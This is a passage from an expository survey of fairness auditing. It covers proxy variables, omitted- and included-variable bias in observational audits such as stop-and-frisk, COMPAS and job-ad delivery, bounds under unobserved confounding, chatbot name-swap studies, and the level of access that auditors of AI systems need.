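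The auditor needs an outcome closer to the decision's purpose, because more data of the same kind would not help. One example is a later medical examination that doesn't depend on whether the patient could afford to come back. Group membership can similarly distort a feature used as a control, as the next section explains.

Sometimes there is no suitable outcome. To judge the models that favored academics from poorer countries, an auditor would have to measure how much each requester needed the paper. Lenders have partial records, because they see repayment only for loans they approved.

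A reference based on eighty examples also leaves out what a model learned in training. This makes no difference in the simulation, because the numbers are invented. In a real hospital, a model might have learned from medical research that a certain occupation damages the lungs, even if the examples are too few to show it. An auditor could include such evidence in the regression's prior, but would need to justify it independently of the model under test.

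### Whether accurate proxies should be allowed

Even a perfect reference settles only a statistical question, and Wu and Xiao leave open whether using a proxy is lawful or fair. One view is that treating groups differently can be appropriate. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) argues that many bias tests reward models for ignoring group membership when people want it considered. It proposes measuring whether a model can treat groups differently and whether it does so only when it should. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) adds that forcing identical treatment can cause serious factual errors. Both papers mainly concern models that have access to group membership, but the argument extends to proxies. If people in a polluted neighborhood are sicker, a triage model that ignores the neighborhood may leave them waiting too long.

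The opposing view is that some features should not carry a group difference, however well they predict. In *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* (2016), the auditor lists the "redlining attributes" and finds indirect discrimination whenever the effect through them exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$SE_{\pi_i}(c^+, c^-) > \tau \quad\text{or}\quad SE_{\pi_i}(c^-, c^+) > \tau$$

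Here $SE_{\pi_i}$ is the effect on the decision of switching the protected attribute between its two values, $c^+$ and $c^-$, through the listed features only. The test does not include the features' predictive value. *PopResume* likewise treats any effect through names and addresses as impermissible, but acknowledges that this classification is a normative choice.

With a threshold of 5 points, this test would flag DeepSeek in Wu and Xiao's simulation both when the proxies predicted nothing and when they predicted a great deal. It would also flag the true risk rule, whose effect reached 27 points. The two views therefore agree about proxies that predict nothing but disagree about accurate ones.

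A strict ban protects people from being judged by the average of their neighbors, and it prevents a model from passing on the results of past discrimination. Its drawbacks depend on whether a better measurement is available. If neighborhood predicts lung disease only because of the air, a lung test can replace it with little loss of accuracy. If no test exists, a ban may harm the sick people it is meant to protect. Who benefits also matters, since a proxy for poverty may raise poor patients' priority in triage but lower poor applicants' chances of getting a loan.

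A pending case shows that a policy's purpose can matter as well as its accuracy. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports on a Maryland school district that began to consider the poverty levels of applicants' schools in admissions to its selective programs. The share of Asian American students then fell. A group of parents argues that the policy, though neutral on its face, aims to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. Lower courts dismissed the case because Asian American students were not underrepresented relative to their share of applicants. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to decide whether the parents have enough evidence of discrimination to continue. An audit like Wu and Xiao's could compare the weight the district gave to school poverty with how well it predicts students' later results,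 but it could not show why the district chose to consider school poverty.

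## Auditing deployed systems whose inputs the auditor cannot set

Wu and Xiao could change a patient's insurer and run the prompt again. Outsiders can rarely do this with a system in daily use, such as a lender's model or the algorithm that decides who sees a job advertisement. They usually have only logs, recorded outcomes or figures that the operator publishes. An audit of such material is called observational because it analyzes cases as they occurred, so it is subject to the confounding that a controlled prompt removes.

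Some laws require little more than a comparison of outcomes across groups. New York City's Local Law 144, a case study in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), requires a yearly independent bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor compares how often a tool selects candidates of each race and sex. This can reveal a disparity, but the cause may lie in who applied, what their applications contained or how the tool weighed them.

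### What the records leave out

A log may omit something that influenced the decision. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, which uses records of 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York from 2008 to 2011. They examined whether officers frisked (patted down) people of different races equally often when the risk of a hidden weapon was the same. Officers recorded the reasons for each stop on a standard form, but the form might omit a suspicious answer or a nervous glance.

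The records also cover only people the police had stopped, and the police found out whether a person carried a weapon only if they frisked that person. By the study's estimates, 2.7% of the white pedestrians who were stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of Black and 1.7% of Hispanic pedestrians. Officers may therefore have stopped Black and Hispanic people on weaker evidence, though these averages alone don't prove it. If they did, equal frisk rates among the people they stopped would not mean equal treatment, because many of the Black and Hispanic pedestrians in the data should not have been stopped.

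Missing overlap between groups is harder to fix in logs than in an experiment. If a bank's records contain no rich applicants from country A, the auditor can't create one and submit an application. Even where both groups appear, the answer may depend on how much weight each case gets. For example, officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than low-risk Black ones, but the reverse was true at high risk, so which group the police treated worse depends on the level of risk.

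### When a control carries the disparity

An analyst worried about omitted-variable bias may adjust for everything in the records. That can cause the opposite problem, included-variable bias, in which a control removes part of the disparity the audit is meant to find.

The classic case is *Griggs v. Duke Power*, decided by the US Supreme Court in 1971. The company promoted only workers with a high school diploma, which had little to do with how well they did the job, and fewer Black workers had one. A later version of the police paper, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues' *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, turns the case into a small model. Experience is the same in both groups, and a worker's chance of promotion depends on experience, but only for those with a diploma. With a correlation of −0.4 between being Black and having a diploma, the model gives these figures:

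| | Share with a diploma | Promoted, with diploma | Promoted, without diploma | Promoted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black workers | 30% | 50% | 0% | 15% |
| White workers | 70% | 50% | 0% | 35% |

A regression that adjusts for experience and the diploma finds no effect of race, which shows that the company did not look at race. This is consistent with the 20-point gap found when adjusting for experience alone, which shows how much the company's rule held back Black workers with the same experience.

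Few controls are as clearly irrelevant as that diploma, since most features predict the outcome at least a little. Jung and colleagues therefore replace the long list of controls with one number, the estimated risk $\mu_i$ that person $i$ has a weapon. If $a_i$ is 1 when an officer frisks the person and $c_i$ is the person's race, the risk-adjusted regression is

$$\text{logit}\,P(a_i = 1) = \theta_{c_i} + g(\mu_i)$$

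Here $g$ is a flexible curve. Each recorded feature matters only to the extent that it predicts a weapon.

The choice of controls changed the result. Officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black ones and 58% of the Hispanic ones, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic pedestrians. Adjusting for every recorded feature reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Adjusting for risk alone raised it to about 2, because the white pedestrians who were stopped were more likely to be armed. The full set of controls included "furtive movements", which correlated with race but barely predicted weapons. Officers also wrote these descriptions themselves, so the descriptions may reflect their reaction to a person's race.

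The researchers checked the method by simulating officers who ignored race but responded to poor predictors. The regression with every control showed no disparity, while the risk-adjusted regression recovered the true odds ratios of 1.6 and 1.7.

The method assumes that finding weapons is the only legitimate reason for a frisk. The police might argue that frisks also deter crime in dangerous neighborhoods. Adding location to the regression lowered the ratio for Hispanic pedestrians from 1.9 to 1.6 and left the ratio for Black pedestrians at about 2.0. But if location poorly predicts where frisks are useful, adjusting for it reintroduces included-variable bias.

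### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over an observational audit concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica ran a logistic regression of the scores on race, age, sex, criminal history and whether the person later reoffended. With the factors other than race held equal, Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to receive a higher score.

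Cynthia Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker replied in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020) that this result depended on how ProPublica modelled age. They partly reconstructed COMPAS from the same data and found that its scores fell with age along a curve. After they subtracted that curve, the remainder of the scores did not necessarily depend on race, except through age and criminal history.

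Age could produce such a result. ProPublica sorted defendants into three age bands, one of which ran from 25 to 45. Suppose the score falls by 0.1 points with each year of age, and that within this band Black defendants average 31 years and white defendants 35. Black defendants in the band would score 0.4 points higher on average than white defendants, even if age alone affected the score. This is omitted-variable bias even though the regression includes age bands, because the bands discard age differences within each band.

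Race is not among the 137 questions behind the score, so COMPAS could not use it directly. Any remaining effect of race in a regression must come from other inputs, such as a question about whether a parent had ever been in jail, or from a badly fitted curve. Neither side had the formula or all the questionnaire answers, so neither could tell which. Rudin, Wang and Coker concluded that such models should be public.

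A better regression would not have resolved most of the public debate, which was about whether the program's errors should be equally common in both groups or its scores should mean the same thing in both. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) follows the legal scholar Deborah Hellman in arguing that this is a choice between values.

### Job advertisements in pairs

An auditor who can't set a system's inputs can sometimes influence them. For example, anyone can buy an advertisement on Facebook or LinkedIn and see a summary of who received it. The buyer doesn't control which users are online, what other advertisers bid or what the platform knows about each user. If mostly men see an advertisement for software engineers, the platform may be favoring men, or more of the qualified people online may be men.

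Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann dealt with this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by buying advertisements in pairs. Both jobs in a pair required similar qualifications, but the two employers had workforces with different shares of women. One pair advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers were men, and at Instacart, where many were women. The researchers ran both at the same time for the same target audience, so differences in qualifications or in who was online should affect both equally. If $\hat{s}_1$ and $\hat{s}_2$ are the shares of women among the $n_1$ and $n_2$ people who saw each advertisement, and $\hat{s}$ is the share in both together, the test is

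$$Z = \frac{\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_2}{\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

With 10,000 viewers each and shares of 50% and 45%, $Z$ is about 7, a difference far larger than chance would explain. On Facebook, delivery was skewed in the same direction as the existing workforces, and the researchers concluded that qualifications could not explain the skew. They found no such skew on LinkedIn.

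Like matching, pairing balances only the factors the auditor has thought of. Domino's and Instacart also differ in their brands, and women may click more often on one than on the other. The platform could then produce the skew by predicting clicks, without using gender. The skew would still be harmful, since women would see fewer of some jobs, but the auditor couldn't tell whether the platform responded to gender or to habits that go with it. Pairs are also hard to find for occupations in which every employer has a similar workforce.

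The same researchers later applied the method to education ads in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) and found evidence of racial discrimination by Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta had changed how it delivered ads for housing, jobs and credit after earlier audits and legal action, but not for education.

*Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* deals with auditors who have to guess viewers' race or gender. Wrong guesses make disparities look smaller. If the guesses are right for 80% of women and 80% of men, a true difference of 5 points appears as (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) × 5 = 3 points. An auditor who knows the error rates can recover the true difference by dividing the measured one by 0.6.

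### How strong an unseen factor would have to be

As with a rewriter's side effects, an auditor can ask how strong an unseen factor would have to be to explain the result. This method, called sensitivity analysis, goes back to the 1950s debate over smoking and lung cancer.

Suppose a system rejects 30% of group A and 20% of group B, and 60% of A but only 30% of B have some unrecorded problem in their files. If the problem multiplies the chance of rejection by $k$, it accounts for the whole disparity when

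$$\frac{1 + 0.6(k-1)}{1 + 0.3(k-1)} = \frac{30\%}{20\%}, \qquad k \approx 4.3$$

The problem would have to raise the chance of rejection from 10% to 43%. Someone who knows the system can judge whether anything that important could be missing from the records.

Jung and colleagues allowed for an unseen factor that triples both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, and that may be more common in one race than another. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk at equal risk. To check whether tripling was a large enough allowance, they took simulated data with a known disparity and deleted 20 recorded circumstances of the stop, such as "fits description". The range of estimates still included the true disparity. This suggests the allowance is large enough for missing factors that resemble the recorded ones, but an officer's unrecorded impression of a suspect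 could have more influence than any of the recorded circumstances.

The later version of the paper uses a simpler measure, the average error $\epsilon$ in the estimated risks. The auditor finds the largest and smallest disparity consistent with

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|R_i - \hat{R}_i| \le \epsilon$$

where $R_i$ is the true risk and $\hat{R}_i$ the estimate. Since only 1.5% to 2.7% of the people in each group carried weapons, an average error of one percentage point would already be large.

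### Bounds on who received Paxlovid

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) studied whether Black, white and Asian patients who needed the COVID-19 drug Paxlovid, meaning they would have died without it, were equally likely to get it. Nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died without the drug, but records from before it was available show how often similar patients died untreated.

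Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50. Even if all 10 patients who would survive are among the 50, at least 40 of those in need received treatment. The treatment rate among the needy therefore lies between 40/90 and 50/90, or 44% and 56%. In general, if $p$ is the share treated and $r$ the share who would die,

$$\frac{\max(0,\; p + r - 1)}{r} \;\le\; \text{rate among the needy} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\, r)}{r}$$

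If both shares are 30%, the bounds run from 0% to 100%, but recorded features can narrow them. Suppose a quarter of the patients are frail, and that 90% of frail patients would die and 90% receive treatment, while both figures are 10% for everyone else. The overall shares are still 30%, but averaging the bounds over the two kinds of patient puts the rate between 67% and 100%.

For Paxlovid, these bounds were uninformative because deaths were rare and treatment was more common than death. Byun and colleagues therefore added an assumption about the strength of unseen factors. Among patients with the same recorded features, those who would die and those who would survive may differ in their chance of treatment by at most a factor $\gamma$. Then

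$$\frac{p}{r + \gamma(1-r)} \;\le\; \text{rate among the needy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{r + (1-r)/\gamma}$$

The two bounds meet at $\gamma = 1$ and move apart as $\gamma$ grows. The bounds for Black patients stayed separate from those for white patients up to $\gamma = 1.11$, and from those for Asian patients up to $\gamma = 1.21$. Black patients had the lower rate in both comparisons.

To judge whether 1.11 is large, the researchers omitted diabetes from the model and found that it affected treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. They conclude that only an unobserved variable more influential than diabetes could explain the disparity.

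The result is less secure than that suggests, because the margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is thin. Diabetes greatly affects the risk of severe illness, but a factor of 1.09 means it hardly changed who got the drug. Patients have to start Paxlovid within five days of their first symptoms, so how quickly they sought care could easily have affected who got it more than diabetes did. The method also assumes that similar patients faced the same risk before and after the drug arrived, but the Omicron variant was spreading at about that time.

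In another respect, the result is stronger than it looks. When deaths are rare, the bounds are close to $p/\gamma$ and $p\gamma$. The two groups' bounds overlap at $\gamma = 1.11$ only if unseen factors raised treatment among needy Black patients and lowered it among needy white patients. If doctors favored sicker patients to the same degree in both groups, the ratio between the groups would hardly change.

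Auditors with records from before a system was introduced can also compare its predictions with past human decisions. Binkyte and colleagues propose estimating the total effect of a protected attribute on those decisions and subtracting it from the effect on the algorithm's predictions. If loan officers approved group A 10 percentage points less often than group B, all else being equal, and the algorithm does so 15 points less often, the algorithm has added 5 points to the gap. The method doesn't require access to the algorithm's code. An unmeasured factor cancels out only if it influenced the officers and the algorithm equally, which is doubtful when the officers met the applicants in person.

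### What a chatbot product hides

Unlike a lender's model, a chatbot accepts prompts from anyone, but the product may also send the model hidden instructions (a system prompt), stored facts about the user and retrieved documents. An auditor can still measure the effect of swapping names in the visible text, but users' names often reach the model in other ways.

Memory can also contaminate the audit. If an auditor tests "Lakisha" and then "Emily" from one account, the chatbot's memory may carry the first name into the second test. Using a new account for each name avoids this, but few real users have accounts like these.

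Companies may update a model without announcing it. If the auditor runs all the prompts for group A on Monday and all those for group B on Friday, an update on Wednesday will look like a disparity. Sending the group A and group B versions of each prompt together, in random order, prevents this. Repeating a fixed set of prompts every day shows when the system changed.

Auditors often drop refusals before comparing answers, which can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a model answers all 100 requests from group B and approves 60. Of 100 requests from group A, it refuses to answer 30 and approves 42 of the other 70. The approval rate among answered requests is 60% in both groups, but among all requests it is 42% for A and 60% for B. Randomly assigning the names that signal group doesn't prevent this, because the name affects which requests stay in the data. The auditor should report refusals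 as a separate outcome and include them when calculating the approval rate.

### OpenAI's name swaps on real conversations

A developer has none of these difficulties with its own product. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI took 1.1 million real English prompts from paying ChatGPT users and generated new responses as if the user had a different name. They used the opening message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next.

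The names reached the model in the two ways the product allowed. Memory stores notes such as "User's name is Ashley", and Custom Instructions is a profile that users write themselves. The model receives this profile with a hidden message that describes the profile as "not relevant to 99% of requests".

GPT-4o then compared the responses to a female and a male name without knowing which was which. It judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Random variation will sometimes produce such a pair, so the researchers subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes:

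$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

For example, "ECE" can refer to early childhood education or to electrical and computer engineering. If the model suggests each kind of project half the time regardless of the name, 25% of the pairs will match the stereotype and 25% will reverse it, so $H$ is zero. For one real prompt about ECE, the mix of suggestions differed between the names, but the difference disappeared when the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the prompt.

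On a random sample of chats, $H$ was below 0.1% for every model. It was highest when users asked for a story, at over 2% for the old GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1% for the others. Quality ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. The researchers also tested versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, the final training stage, on 19 kinds of chat where bias was more likely. The finished models had about a fifth as much gender bias as these earlier versions, which suggests that reinforcement learning, or other late changes, reduced it.

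The gender results are more reliable than the racial ones. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with average human ratings at 0.86 for gender, but only 0.67 for comparisons of Black and white names and 0.34 for Hispanic and white names. The study also removed the few prompts that revealed the user's gender or race, and it held each person's topic and writing style fixed, so it can't detect a penalty for dialect.

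Outsiders can repeat part of this work, because Eloundou and colleagues published the hidden message for Custom Instructions. They could not share the users' prompts, and developers using the API can't reproduce Memory exactly. The bias measured through Memory was about 2.15 times as large as through Custom Instructions, although the same tasks ranked high on both (a correlation of 0.94). An outside audit that copied the published method would therefore find less than half the effect on users whose names were in Memory. It also could not have tested the versions of the models from before reinforcement learning, which were never public.

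### Country "exchange rates" that change with the task

Even a well-designed audit in one setting may not describe the same model in another. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They asked the model many times which of two outcomes it preferred and estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses it. For each country $X$, they then fitted a curve to the utility of saving $N$ lives:

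$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

The exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that gives the same utility as one life in another. If both countries have the same slope $a$, this is

$$\frac{N_{\text{US}}}{N_{\text{Japan}}} = e^{(b_{\text{Japan}} - b_{\text{US}})/a}$$

A modest preference can thus produce a large rate. With a difference of 0.5 in $b$, the rate is 1.6 if $a = 1$ and 12 if $a = 0.2$. A small slope $a$ means the number of lives hardly affects the model's choices, so a large rate may reflect insensitivity to quantity as much as a strong preference between countries.

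The rates also don't show why the model prefers one country. A preference for poorer countries could explain why GPT-4o valued Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones, but income can't be the whole explanation because Japan is rich.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such preferences hold when the model is doing a particular task. Five models, not including GPT-4o, made the same kind of choices either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

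In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. Their choices differed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between two contexts. The rate was also 37% for Llama-3.3-70B alone, but rewording the prompt changed that model's choices significantly in only 10% of tests, and changing the randomness of its answers did so in 5%. Relative to their own averages, all five models leaned more toward the Global South in video scripts and more toward the Global North when asked without context. An audit that asks questions without context would therefore tend to overstate how much these models favor the North in other kinds of writing.

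The second experiment covered 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in seven world regions. The outcomes stayed in broadly the same order across the five contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio of their utilities across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest.

That figure compares utilities rather than numbers of lives, so it does not directly test the ten-to-one rate. It also exaggerates the effect of context, because noise alone makes the largest of five estimates bigger than the smallest, and a ratio can double when a utility near zero moves from 0.2 to 0.1. But the ratio was also unstable for major outcomes. When Trhlik and colleagues compared human lives with receiving $1 million or $100 million, it still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

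The models may have been imitating what a Reddit user would write, with no change in their own preferences. An auditor of a product that writes Reddit posts would find the same disparity either way, but imitation would affect its attribution, because the task would then be part of the cause, along with how the model treats a country's name.

### How much access an audit needs

A black-box audit tests a product only through its inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of access from three others. The last column applies the paper's categories to group disparities.

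| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds to the study of a disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for chosen inputs | The effect of swapping a group cue |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Shifts too small to change the answer |
| White-box | The whole model, including its weights and internal activity | Tests of which internal features affect the output |
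| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, deployment details and internal tests | The hidden parts of the input, and what real users send |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss unusual failures because testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs. The tests also can't show which part of a system caused a result. If a chatbot refuses requests in African American English more often, for instance, the cause may be the model or a filter in front of it, and each needs a different repair. Developers who know the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem.

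Cen and Alur view black-box access more favorably and consider it the minimum that every auditor should have. They argue mainly that outputs are better evidence than training data, because skewed data may not lead to skewed decisions, while a difference in outputs between two inputs definitely comes from the system. Comparing outputs also works after the developer retrains the model, and it can cover situations that haven't occurred yet. They accept that such comparisons reveal nothing about a developer's intentions and that some audits need more than black-box access.

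They also compare an audit to a legal case, with the null hypothesis corresponding to the presumption of innocence. If the law presumes that a system treats groups equally, the auditor has to prove a disparity, so poor access protects the developer. If the law presumes unequal treatment, the developer has to show that any difference lies within a set margin, as in the equivalence tests described earlier, and poor access counts against the developer.

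The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Black-box access lets an auditor measure the total effect of a name or dialect if the auditor controls everything the model receives, but it isn't enough to find out which part of a product causes the effect or how large the disparity is among real users.

Some developers have voluntarily let outside evaluators test their leading models. Casper and colleagues report that, as far as was publicly known in early 2024, these evaluators had black-box access and limited documentation. To repeat OpenAI's name-swap study, even an evaluator with white-box access would need permission to use customers' conversations.
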